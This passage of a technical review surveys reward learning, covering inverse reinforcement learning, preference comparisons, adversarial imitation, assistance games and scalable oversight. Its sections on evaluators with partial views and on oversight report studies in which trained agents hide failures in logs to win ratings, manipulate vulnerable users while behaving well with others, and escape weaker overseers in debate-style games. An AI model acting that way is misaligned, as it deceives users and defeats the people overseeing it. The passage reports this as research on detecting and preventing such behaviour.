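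The method needs a definite goal state, and it treats everything about the demonstration except progress towards that state as a limitation of the interface. This is another normative assumption, and it is reasonable for a joystick that moves one axis at a time. But in some simulations the researchers restricted the demonstrator to 5–10% of the robot's range of action, to represent operators who work slowly for safety. A learner that removes this restriction goes faster even if the operator had a good reason to go slowly.

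### Describing what ruins an attempt

People cannot demonstrate some tasks even slowly. Song, Mittal and Jain (2026), in *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, chose three tasks that skilled operators nearly always failed when controlling a robot through a virtual-reality headset. The tasks were carrying a plate of eight small tomatoes, passing a marker from one gripper to the other and standing it upright, and pouring wine into a glass held by a robotic hand with 15 joints. Operators could still see what went wrong, such as the plate tilting too far.

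The GLIDE system turns such failures into short programs called guardrails, which alter the operator's risky commands before the robot executes them. An AI coding agent reads a description of the task and the control software, predicts how attempts might fail, and writes the first guardrails. The operator then makes ten attempts, the agent studies the recordings and revises the guardrails, and the cycle repeats. In one round of the marker task, the operator got the marker upright in nine out of ten attempts and then knocked it over when letting go. The agent added a release phase, in which the gripper holds its position while the fingers open and may then move only upwards and slowly.

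| Success rate over ten trials | Tomatoes | Marker | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, no guardrails | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Operator, guardrails written by a human expert | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Operator, GLIDE's first guardrails | 60% | 70% | 0% |
| Operator, after one revision | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| Operator, after two revisions | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| Robot alone, guardrails off | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| Robot alone, guardrails on | 70% | 60% | 60% |

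The last two rows use the same policy, which learned to copy the commands from both successful and failed attempts. Without guardrails, it never delivered the tomatoes. A policy trained on the operators' unaided attempts succeeded at most 20% of the time even with guardrails, so the better data also mattered.

With only ten trials, seven successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Song and colleagues also picked the best of the three rounds by its score on those same trials, which biases the final figures upward. The change from 0% to 90% on the wine task is far too large for this to explain, but the change from 60% to 70% on the tomatoes is only one extra success.

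GLIDE makes demonstrations possible but doesn't infer a reward from them. The guardrails prohibit certain commands, and the policy copies the commands that are still allowed. Neither ranks two successful ways to carry the plate, so a learner can't use them to search for a better one. New equipment might also need new guardrails.

### Choosing the better of two clips

People can often recognise good behaviour that they could neither perform nor describe in code. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this ability to train neural networks. Their method runs three processes at the same time:

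1. A policy acts in the environment, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the reward that a reward model predicts.
2. A person sees pairs of clips of the policy's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equal, or says that they can't be compared.
3. The reward model adjusts to fit all the answers so far.

The third process uses the same Bradley–Terry loss that T-REX later applied to ranked demonstrations. To allow for careless answers, Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. They also trained several reward models and asked people about the pairs on which the models disagreed most, although on some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

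In their best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat, from 900 comparisons made in under an hour. A person would find it hard to demonstrate this by controlling the robot's joints, or to write a reward function for it. Each choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, so the comparisons supplied at most about 900 bits. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, and because there is no true score for a backflip, the evidence of success is what they saw in the videos.

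They also tested the method on tasks that have a true score, which they hid from the learner. On simulated robots, the method nearly matched training on the true score after 700 human comparisons. Results on seven Atari games were mixed. With 5,500 human comparisons, the learner never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. In the driving game Enduro, it did better than the same kind of algorithm trained on the true score. People rewarded any progress towards overtaking, while the true score gave the learner nothing until it had passed a car.

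People have to keep making comparisons during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score, which led to endless identical rallies. The reward model had not been trained on any judgements of this behaviour. This is over-optimisation, and new comparisons can correct it as long as people notice what is wrong.

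### Starting from demonstrations and improving with comparisons

A person can compare only what the learner has already done. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a policy that explores at random makes little progress, so every clip shows failure. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) therefore first trained the policy to copy human demonstrations, then improved it with comparisons. In some experiments they also labelled each demonstration clip as better than an early clip of the policy, which took no human time.

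Combining demonstrations with comparisons beat pure imitation in seven of nine games with only about 1,000 comparisons, and outperformed people at Pong and Enduro. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, comparisons alone produced no progress. In Enduro, however, the demonstrations hurt performance because the demonstrator played poorly.

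Most of these comparisons came from a program that read the true score, not from people. When human contractors made them, the learner did about as well in most games but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors were told to judge only the outcome visible in the clip, but they tended to prefer clips in which the policy seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. The reward model learned to reward the appearance of exploring, and the policy then got stuck repeating fruitless movements. So people who compare behaviour can make systematic errors, just as demonstrators can. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors also disliked seeing the character die, which the game's score doesn't penalise, so their goal differed from the one the score measures.

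### One model for every kind of feedback

Demonstrations and comparisons look like different kinds of data, but one formula covers both. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat each piece of human feedback as a choice $c^*$ from a set of options $C$. A grounding function ψ translates each option into a trajectory of the robot, and the person is Boltzmann-rational about the rewards of those trajectories:

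$$P(c^* \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\psi(c^*))}}{\sum_{c \in C} e^{\beta r(\psi(c))}}.$$

| Feedback | What the person chose from | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | The trajectory itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory they could have shown | The trajectory itself |
| Pushing the robot's arm | Every push they could have given | The robot's planned path, smoothly bent to include the push |
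| Switching the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | The robot's path so far, followed by standing still |

Suppose a robot can take either of two routes over a rug or one route around it. The learner considers two equally likely reward functions. Under the first, going over the rug is worse than going around it by 1, and under the second it is better by 1. With β = 1, a person who compares going over the rug with going around it and picks going around multiplies the odds of the first reward function by $e$, about 2.7. A person who demonstrates the route around the rug multiplies them by 3.7, because they rejected two alternatives instead of one. If the person does both, the odds become about 10 to 1.

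This multiplication assumes that the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward. The assumption fails if the person giving feedback always underestimates how dirty the robot's wheels are.

What the learner should infer also depends on which options the person had, and with demonstrations it has to guess them. If the joystick couldn't steer over the rug, the person had only one route to show, and the demonstration contains no information about the rug. A learner that doesn't know this still multiplies the odds by 3.7. Li and colleagues address a case of this error, in which operators chose the best of the movements that the joystick allowed. Comparisons avoid the error because the learner knows which clips it showed.

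Jeon and colleagues also used the formula to decide which kind of feedback to ask for next. In their experiments, demonstrations were most informative at first, and comparisons were more informative once the learner had a rough estimate of the reward. Ibarz and colleagues had chosen the same order by hand. But Jeon and colleagues warn that if the formula's model of the person is wrong, the robot could infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written.

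### Letting a program check the result

If a verifier (a program or procedure that checks results) can supply the reward, no one has to infer it. The rules of chess and Go did this for the game-playing program AlphaZero. In mathematics, AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that Novikov and colleagues described in 2025, uses an automatic test. A language model proposes changes to a program, the test scores each version, and the best ones become the starting point for more changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, while applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. People who could never have found the new method can still confirm that it is correct by working through the algebra.

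With a verifier, performance is limited by the quality of the search rather than the demonstrator's skill. But the verifier has to capture what people want. Counting multiplications does this for a matrix method. Tests for a computer program cover only the behaviour somebody thought to test, and a program that passes them may still be insecure or impossible to maintain. For advice to a patient or the plan of a city, nobody has a program that can tell a good answer from a bad one, and writing one would mean specifying the reward function that IRL is meant to infer. This gap is one reason researchers have tried to use IRL to teach language models to reason without verifiers.

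### Judges who need help

Comparisons are of little use when people can't tell which result is better. For example, a person can't judge a million-line program in an hour. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed learning a reward function from interaction with the user and optimising it by reinforcement learning, much as in the backflip experiment. To extend this to harder tasks, they suggested applying the method recursively.

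The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes the recursion, in which people train a first agent, $A_0$, using only their own feedback. They then use $A_0$ to help evaluate a second agent, $A_1$, on a harder task, use $A_1$ to help evaluate $A_2$, and so on. For the million-line program, one helper might search for inputs that make it crash, another might summarise what each part does, and the person would judge the program using both reports.

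This assumes that judging a result with help is easier than producing it, and that the helpers are trustworthy. If each level of helpers preserves the right verdict 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the verdict after five levels is right about 77% of the time. Errors could grow faster if a flawed helper trains the next one to share its flaw. The survey adds that people would need tools for inspecting the reward models and the agents, to detect deception that the feedback doesn't reveal.

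In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how well this kind of chain would work. They had language models of different abilities play games in which a weaker overseer tries to catch or correct a stronger opponent, and rated both sides with Elo scores, as in chess. They then calculated how often a chain would succeed if each overseer, once checked, helped to oversee the next. Against a system 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer, the chain succeeded 52% of the time in a debating game and less than 15% of the time in the other three games. These calculations come from simplified games, but they suggest that recursion alone doesn't guarantee successful oversight and that success depends heavily on the task.

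### Strong students of weak teachers

Another possibility is that a capable model may learn the right lesson from poor supervision. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with a small language model in place of the human. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovered:

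$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model trained on weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model trained on correct labels} - \text{weak model}}.$$

For example, a weak model might get 60% of answers right, while a strong model gets 90% when trained on correct labels and 75% when trained on the weak model's labels. The recovered share is then one half. A share of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weak model that labelled its training data.

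The students usually did better than their teachers. With a GPT-2-level supervisor, GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks when the researchers added a term to the training loss that let it disagree confidently with its labels. The results were much weaker for reward modelling, the task most like inferring what people want. When the large model learned from weak labels which of two chatbot answers people prefer, it usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. These results are for 2023 models, and today's models may generalise differently.

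A larger model can improve on its teacher because it learned something about the task in its earlier training, and the teacher's scattered mistakes don't fit any rule it has learned. It may not correct systematic errors, because a student that fits its labels well enough will reproduce them. This is Christiano's objection to treating the most accurate model of a person as the best one. Burns and colleagues acknowledged that this could make the human case harder than their experiment. Language models learn from text written by people, so human mistakes may be easier for them to imitate than those of a small network.

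### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Even an expert judge can be misled if some of the behaviour is hidden. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses RLHF with an evaluator who sees only part of each trajectory and judges the whole by forming a belief about the rest. Ordinary RLHF then favours the policy that looks best to the evaluator, which may not be the best policy.

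In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an AI agent installs software and a person reads the log. Suppose the installation fails half the time, and a person who sees a log without errors is 90% sure it worked. An agent that reports errors honestly gets an average rating of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. An agent that suppresses error messages always produces a clean log and gets 0.9. Both succeed equally often, but training favours the one that hides its failures. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They also identify a second failure, overjustification, in which the agent gives up some real performance to make its good work more visible, for instance by filling the log with details that nobody needs.

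The evaluator's judgements in this model may be reasonable given what they can see. The error comes from the learner's assumption that the evaluator judged what actually happened. Given what the evaluator saw and how they form beliefs, the learner can sometimes infer the true reward. Lang and colleagues show that in other cases, several reward functions remain possible even with this knowledge and unlimited feedback, so the reward is again only partially identifiable.

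*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a related failure in experiments with simulated users. When only 2% of users were easy to manipulate, the trained language models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. An audit of average behaviour would probably miss the manipulation.

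### Helping with a goal that only the person knows

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) cites these last two results as reasons to seek an alternative to RLHF. Its alternative is the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and a machine act in the same environment and share one reward function, $R(s, a_H, a_R; \theta)$, which depends on the state $s$, the person's action $a_H$ and the machine's action $a_R$. The person knows the parameters $\theta$, which describe the goal. The machine has to infer them from the person's actions, and it acts while still uncertain about them.

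Uncertainty about the goal can make it better for a machine to wait or ask than to act. Suppose an assistant helping to build a house earns 1 for each correct block and −1 for each wrong one. If it is 60% sure that a block belongs in a certain place, placing the block now earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. If the person's next move will settle the question, waiting earns 0.6 on average, less a little for the delay. The assistant also gains nothing by making the house look finished, because its reward depends on the real goal and not on the person's opinion of the result.

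Solving such a game is hard, and earlier studies used games with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in a simplified version of Minecraft, where the goal is to build one of about $10^{400}$ possible houses. The person sees a transparent blueprint of the house, while the assistant sees only the blocks and the person's actions. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because most blocks it placed early in training were wrong.

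AssistanceZero separates inferring the goal from deciding how to act. One part of its network predicts which type of block belongs in each place, and another predicts the person's next action. A tree search like AlphaZero's uses these predictions to try out sequences of moves before choosing one. With a simulated person, this assistant built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best version of the standard algorithm, and reduced the person's building actions from 200 to 158.

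Laidlaw and colleagues then tested an assistant of this kind, AssistanceZero, with 16 people. After a practice round, each participant built the same house four times, in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants liked how it learned from corrections. When a player broke one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the other wrong ones. The study is small and doesn't include an assistant trained by full RLHF, which the researchers considered hard to apply in this game.

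### Why an assistant still needs a model of the person

An assistance game is still vulnerable to human error, because the assistant learns about the goal only by interpreting what the person does. It also needs a simulated person to practise with during training. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of this person. Two used reinforcement learning to build the house as well as possible, one of them approximately Boltzmann-rational. Three imitated recordings of five real players, and three combined imitation with planning. The table shows one model of each kind. Prediction error is the average negative log probability that the model gave to the actions of people playing alone, so lower is better.

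| Builder | Prediction error | House finished after 3 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximately Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 79% | 100% |
| Imitation only | 1.89 | 9% | 71% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 26% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 95% |

The Boltzmann-rational model built far faster than any real player and predicted people's actions very badly. The imitator predicted them best, but its small errors accumulated and it fell behind. The combined model came closest to human speed and produced the best assistants, while the two reward-maximising models produced the worst. The standard assumption of IRL was therefore a poor basis for helping people, even in a block-building game.

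The researchers could build the better model because they knew what the players wanted. Each player had a blueprint, so the researchers could recognise any departure from it as a mistake or a detour. They also supplied the reward for every possible house, so the assistant only had to infer which house the player wanted. Reddy, Dragan and Levine also relied on known goals, in their case to learn people's false beliefs.

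To apply the idea to chatbots, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest having one language model play a user with a hidden task and another judge whether the conversation achieved it. This would reward the chatbot for asking questions and make fooling the user less useful. The two language models would serve as the human model and the verifier, so any systematic difference between simulated and real users would affect how the chatbot interprets people. The same problem can occur in Minecraft if a player misreads the blueprint and builds every wall one block too low. An assistant whose human model doesn't include that mistake will infer that the player wants a lower house and help to build it.

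## How was reward inference extended to neural networks?

Training a neural network to output a reward is fairly easy when people compare clips, because the learner is given both options. Demonstrations are harder to use because they show only what someone did, so the learner has to work out what else the person could have done and how good that would have been. Early methods did this by solving a complete reinforcement learning problem after every change to the reward. Most of the progress from 2015 onwards came from reducing this computation, and some methods did so by no longer learning a reusable reward.

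### Where the cost arises

In the maximum entropy model of Ziebart and colleagues, the probability of a trajectory τ is proportional to $e^{R_\theta(\tau)}$, where $R_\theta(\tau)$ is its total reward. They used one weight for each feature, but θ can just as well hold the weights of a neural network. The learner maximises the average log-likelihood of $N$ demonstrations:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_\theta(\tau_i) - \log Z(\theta), \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\tau} e^{R_\theta(\tau)}.$$

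The first term only requires running the network on the demonstrations. The difficulty is $Z$, which sums over every possible trajectory. The derivative of $\log Z$ is the average of $\nabla R_\theta$ over the trajectories that the model predicts, so

$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = \sum_{s,a} \big(\rho_E(s,a) - \rho_\theta(s,a)\big)\, \nabla r_\theta(s,a).$$

Here $r_\theta(s,a)$ is the reward for a single step, $\rho_E$ is the demonstrator's occupancy measure, and $\rho_\theta$ is the occupancy measure of someone who behaves as the current reward predicts. Suppose the driver takes the main road on 80% of mornings and the learner starts with rewards of zero, which predict an even split. The driver's frequencies are 0.8 for the main road and 0.16 for the lane, while the predicted frequencies are 0.5 and 0.4. The update therefore raises the reward for the main road and lowers it for the lane.

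The new rewards predict a different split, so the learner has to compute $\rho_\theta$ again. As Parr points out, each update requires finding the best policy for the current reward and how often that policy visits each state. With four states, this is almost instant. But if a robot needs an hour of practice to learn a policy for one reward function, 1,000 updates take about six weeks.

### A network in place of hand-picked features

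Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept this procedure but replaced the weighted sum of features with a neural network. They used the difference between the two occupancy measures as the error signal and backpropagated it through the network to adjust the weights.

In one of their tests, the network learned a reward rule that a weighted sum can't express. They coloured each square of a grid red or blue at random. A square had a positive reward if exactly four of the nine squares in and around it were blue, a negative reward if exactly five were, and no reward otherwise. If each blue square adds a fixed amount, the reward can't rise at four blue squares and then fall at five. The network learned from simulated demonstrators who took random actions 30% of the time, and the learned reward also worked on new random grids. On an easier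 task, an earlier method based on Gaussian processes needed fewer demonstrations.

The reward can be reused wherever the same features keep the same meaning. The computational burden remained, because the algorithm still solves the whole grid at every update. A follow-up, *Watch This* (2016), fed sensor measurements into the network to plan paths through urban environments. There the planner also has a map to work on, unlike a robot arm pouring from a cup.

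### Learning the reward and the policy together

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimated $Z$ from samples. If $M$ trajectories come from a distribution $q$, then

$$Z(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau_j)}}{q(\tau_j)}.$$

Dividing by $q$ corrects for some trajectories being more likely to be sampled than others. The estimate is poor if the samples miss the trajectories with high rewards. For example, a robot that moves at random will almost never bring the cup near its target, so its samples contain no trajectories with rewards comparable to those of the demonstrations.

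Finn and colleagues therefore drew the samples from the policy the robot was learning. The robot makes a few attempts, the learner uses them to update the reward, and the policy improves a little under the new reward. As the policy improves, its attempts become better samples for estimating $Z$. The robot learns one policy alongside the reward instead of a new policy after each reward update.

They tested the method on a real robot with 25 to 30 human demonstrations per task, given by moving the robot's arm by hand. With the new method, the robot learned to place a plate in a dish rack and succeeded in every trial, while an earlier method that didn't adapt its samples always failed. When the researchers tried to write a reward for this task themselves, the robot cracked a plate. On the harder task of pouring almonds into a cup, the new method succeeded 84.7% of the time and the earlier one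 10%. With a simpler reward that didn't use a neural network, the robot never succeeded at pouring.

The 84.7% success rate is for the policy that the robot learned together with the reward. When Finn and colleagues froze the reward and trained a new policy on it, the success rate for pouring fell to 34%. They found that learned rewards for complex tasks tend to explain the demonstrations only locally, so the reward may be wrong in states that the samples never covered, and a new policy has to pass through such states. The reward for placing the plate, an easier task, worked for new positions in the rack. For pouring, they recommended keeping the policy and discarding the reward.

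### Imitation without a reusable reward

A learner that only has to reproduce behaviour may not need a reward at all. Ho and Ermon (2016) proved in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that inferring a reward by the maximum entropy method and then training a policy on it amounts to finding a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the demonstrator's. If the learner visits a state less often than the demonstrator does, the reward for visiting it rises until the frequencies match. Classic IRL updates the whole reward function, trains the policy fully on it, and then repeats both steps.

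Their algorithm, GAIL, matches the occupancy measures directly. It trains a second network, the discriminator $D$, to estimate the probability that a state-action pair came from the learner and not the demonstrator. The policy $\pi$ tries to make the two impossible to tell apart:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{D}\ \sum_{s,a}\Big(\rho_\pi(s,a)\,\log D(s,a) + \rho_E(s,a)\,\log\big(1 - D(s,a)\big)\Big) - \lambda H(\pi).$$

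Here $\rho_\pi$ and $\rho_E$ are the occupancy measures of the learner and the demonstrator, and the last term rewards the policy for keeping its choices random. Each round improves the discriminator by one step and the policy by one step, with $-\log D$ as the policy's reward.

This reward stops distinguishing between the routes once the learner matches the driver. Suppose the driver takes the main road on 80% of mornings and the learner on 50%. For the best discriminator, $D$ is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.8), or 0.38, for the main road and 0.71 for the lane. The learner therefore gets a reward of 0.96 for the main road and 0.34 for the lane. Once it also takes the main road on 80% of mornings, $D$ is one half for both routes and the two rewards are equal. Anyone who read the final discriminator as the driver's reward function would wrongly conclude that the driver didn't care which route to take.

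Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using demonstrations from agents trained on the true reward. On the harder physics tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance. On the hardest task, making a humanoid walk, it matched the demonstrator, while direct copying never exceeded 60% of the demonstrator's performance. GAIL needed few demonstrations, but it needed about as much practice as the demonstrator had needed to learn from the true reward, so its computational saving is relative to classic IRL.

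*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) says that GAIL doesn't fully qualify as IRL because it does not recover the reward function. If the environment changes, a learner that has only GAIL's policy has no reward function from which to work out a new policy.

### Separating the reward from what follows it

Fu, Luo and Levine (2018), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the discriminator so that it would still contain a reward at the end. In their method, AIRL, $D$ is the probability that a pair came from the demonstrator, and it has a fixed form:

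$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')} + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

When the learner matches the demonstrator, $D$ is again one half, but this now requires $f$ to equal the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probability. For the driver, this logarithm is −0.22 for the main road and −1.61 for the lane, a difference of 1.39, which is the same preference that the Boltzmann rule gave.

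These numbers mix the immediate reward with everything that follows on the present roads. The second formula is meant to separate them. The network $h$ absorbs potential shaping, leaving $g$ with a reward that depends only on the state. Since $g$ has the same value at the junction whichever way the driver turns, it can't contain the shaped reward that made turning into the lane look attractive.

The researchers used two simulated tests to check whether $g$ still worked after the maze or robot changed. In one, they trained on a maze and then moved the wall, so the agent had to go round the other way. In the other, they trained on a four-legged robot and then disabled two of its legs, so it needed a new gait. They then trained new policies on the frozen reward. When AIRL's reward depended only on the state, the new policy did almost as well in the maze as one trained on the true reward. In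 the robot test, the new policy got the damaged robot moving but fell well short of one trained on the true reward. When the reward could also depend on the action, it transferred poorly in both tests.

This is evidence of transfer, but it comes from two simulated tasks whose demonstrators were trained agents. The proof that AIRL finds the true reward, up to a constant, also holds only under narrow conditions. The true reward must depend only on the state, and an action taken in a given state must always have the same outcome. Any two states must also be connected by a chain in which each neighbouring pair can follow directly from some common state.

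The drive to work fails the second condition because of the traffic, and the third because no road leads to the junction. The learner could assign the junction a reward of 3 instead of −1, and a change in $h$ would hide the mistake. If roadworks then sent every car that turned into the lane back to the junction, turning in for ever would be worth 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15 under the learned reward, while the main road would be worth 3 − 0.8 × 1.25 = 2. The learner would never get to work, even though its reward contains no shaping.

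### One function instead of two networks

Training two networks against each other can be unstable. Garg and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, avoided the contest by learning only the action values $Q(s,a)$. Under the maximum entropy model, these values determine both the policy, which is proportional to $e^{Q}$, and the reward:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \log\sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)}.$$

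The learner then solves a single maximisation:

$$\max_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[\phi\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]\big)\big] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}[V(s_0)],$$

where $\rho_E$ is scaled to sum to 1 and $s_0$ is the starting state. The first term raises the implied reward of what the demonstrator did, and the function φ limits how large that reward can grow. The second term holds down the value of the starting state, which depends on all the alternatives. The learner doesn't need a discriminator or a separate policy network, and it can train on recorded demonstrations without any practice.

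The recovered reward is still ambiguous. Adding 5 to the value of driving along the lane doesn't change the driver's behaviour, because there is no other option there. But it raises the implied reward for driving along the lane by 5 and lowers the implied reward for turning into it by 4. This is potential shaping again, and only φ favours one version over another. The $Q$ values depend on the roads and the destination, so IQ-Learn is a good way to imitate someone, but its reward isn't guaranteed to work elsewhere.

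### Exploring where the demonstrator has been

With the methods above, a learner must still discover good behaviour by practice, which can take a very long time. Suppose a task has 20 forks with two branches each, and only one of the 1,048,576 paths earns a reward. A learner that starts at the first fork may have to try most of them.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, Swamy and colleagues (2023) start the learner in states that the demonstrator visited. In a task with about 20 two-way forks, for example, the learner can start where the demonstrator reached the last fork and find the better branch in two attempts. It then moves back one fork at a time and needs about 40 attempts in all. Swamy and colleagues proved that starting from the demonstrator's states can reduce the exploration needed from exponential in the length of the task to polynomial.

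However, when the learner starts from demonstrated states, small errors can in the worst case add up with the square of the task's length, as they do in direct copying. Swamy and colleagues therefore also proposed mixing these starts with ordinary ones. The method requires that the learner can start anywhere, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible on a real robot. It also relies on the demonstrator having visited the right places. If every demonstration goes down the lane, starting from those states won't help the learner discover the main road.

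Large state spaces cause a statistical problem as well as a computational one. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) showed in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* that a learner can't efficiently estimate the whole feasible reward set when there are many states, even if transitions and rewards are linear in a modest number of known features.

They proposed a less ambitious goal, which is for the learner to explore until it can estimate how far the demonstrator falls short of the optimum under any proposed reward function. Kim and colleagues bounded this same shortfall for each flawed demonstrator. The amount of data needed depends on the number of features, not the number of states. The learner can then check whether a reward fits the behaviour, but many rewards will fit, and the check gives no way to choose among them. The guarantee also requires the features to be known in advance,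 which neural networks were supposed to make unnecessary.

### Two hundred million states

For route choice, the environment is a known map, and the main obstacle is its size. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) used 110 million training trips from a two-week period to infer rewards on a road network with about 200 million states.

Barnes and colleagues divided the world into regions, each with its own reward model, and compressed the map, which made training 2.7 times as fast. They also simplified the planning. For the first $H$ steps away from the demonstrated route, their algorithm assigns a probability to every way to continue, with higher probabilities for better ones. Beyond that, it assumes that the driver takes the best route, which a standard shortest-path algorithm finds quickly. With unlimited $H$ this is the maximum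 entropy method, and with $H = 1$ it is the Bayesian one. The algorithm worked best with $H = 10$, when it was slightly more accurate than the full maximum entropy method and trained 70% faster. They suggest that people may plan this way too, weighing the nearby options and approximating the rest.

The table shows how often the recommended route exactly matched the driver's in nine test cities, with the same algorithm for all four learned rewards.

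| Reward | Parameters worldwide | Cars | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time only | – | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Travel time with hand-tuned penalties | – | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Learned, weighted sum of features | 3,900 | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Learned, neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| Learned, a separate number for each link in the road network | 360 million | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Learned, network plus separate numbers | 360 million | 50.3% | 55.6% |

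The final worldwide model for cars took the equivalent of 1.4 years of computing on a single graphics processor, spread over many machines. Compared with the hand-tuned penalties, it raised the share of exact matches from 42.8% to 49.6%, which Barnes and colleagues report as a relative gain of 15.9%. For two-wheelers, where they had no worldwide data, the gain over the hand-tuned penalties was 24.1%. Compared with the next-best IRL method using the same kind of reward, the new algorithm gained only 0.4% for cars and 0.2% for two-wheelers.

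Almost all of the 360 million parameters are specific to individual road links, and the neural network accounts for very few. The link-specific parameters also bring most of the improvement over the weighted sum. They can't help with newly opened roads, and they don't always represent preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. The model learned a large positive reward for driving through it, which improved directions by offsetting the map error.

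The company can still reuse the reward, computing it once for every road and then searching for the best route to any destination. Barnes and colleagues did not use a method such as IQ-Learn because it would need values for each pair of location and destination.

They acknowledge that poor routes in the data will teach the model some false preferences. The trips also came from people using turn-by-turn navigation, who presumably often followed the app's suggestions. Some of the model's agreement with their routes may therefore reflect what earlier versions of Google Maps suggested rather than what the drivers would have chosen themselves.

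### Rewards written as code

A neural reward is hard to inspect, so a mistake like the one about the gate may go unnoticed. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, use a language model to write the reward function as a short Python program. The search works as follows:

1. The language model reads some demonstrations and writes several candidate programs.
2. Each program gets a score for how well it separates the demonstrator's states from those of a random policy.
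3. The language model revises promising programs after seeing the states they misjudge, and the best versions survive. This repeats for many generations.
4. On some tasks, a policy then trains on the best program, and its behaviour provides new negative examples for another round.

The table compares GRACE with GAIL and with training on the true reward. The first four rows are success rates in BabyAI, a grid world in which an agent follows instructions. The last two rows are scores for simulated robots, given as a range where Sapora and colleagues tried two language models.

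| Task | True reward | GRACE | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open two doors | 100% | 100% | 37% |
| Pick up an object at a given location | 21% | 26% | 0% |
| Open the matching door | 79% | 35% | 20% |
| Many tasks, one reward | 95% | 92% | 31% |
| Four-legged robot | 6,239 | 5,707–6,085 | 5,521 |
| Humanoid robot | 6,455 | 5,809–5,921 | 6,521 |

In BabyAI, GRACE used eight demonstrations per task and GAIL 2,000. The comparison is uneven because GRACE's programs read an exact description of each square, while GAIL's discriminator, a small vision-language model, took images as input. Both methods were also given the information that the last state of each demonstration was a success, which demonstrations don't normally include.

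GRACE's rewards separated the demonstrator's states from the others perfectly on every BabyAI task, including in held-out data. Yet a policy trained on its reward opened the matching door only 35% of the time, so a reward can separate the states perfectly and still be poor for learning. Sapora and colleagues chose the scoring formula from AIRL to make the rewards transferable, but their version leaves out the $h$ term that separates reward from shaping. Any transfer would have to come from the reward program itself. A person can at least read the program and see whether it uses a matching colour or just a door's particular location.

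GRACE did worse on the humanoid, probably because language models reason poorly about long lists of joint positions. For each robot task, GRACE needed about 2,000 calls to the language model. Sapora and colleagues accept that neural networks remain better suited to camera images and other rich inputs.

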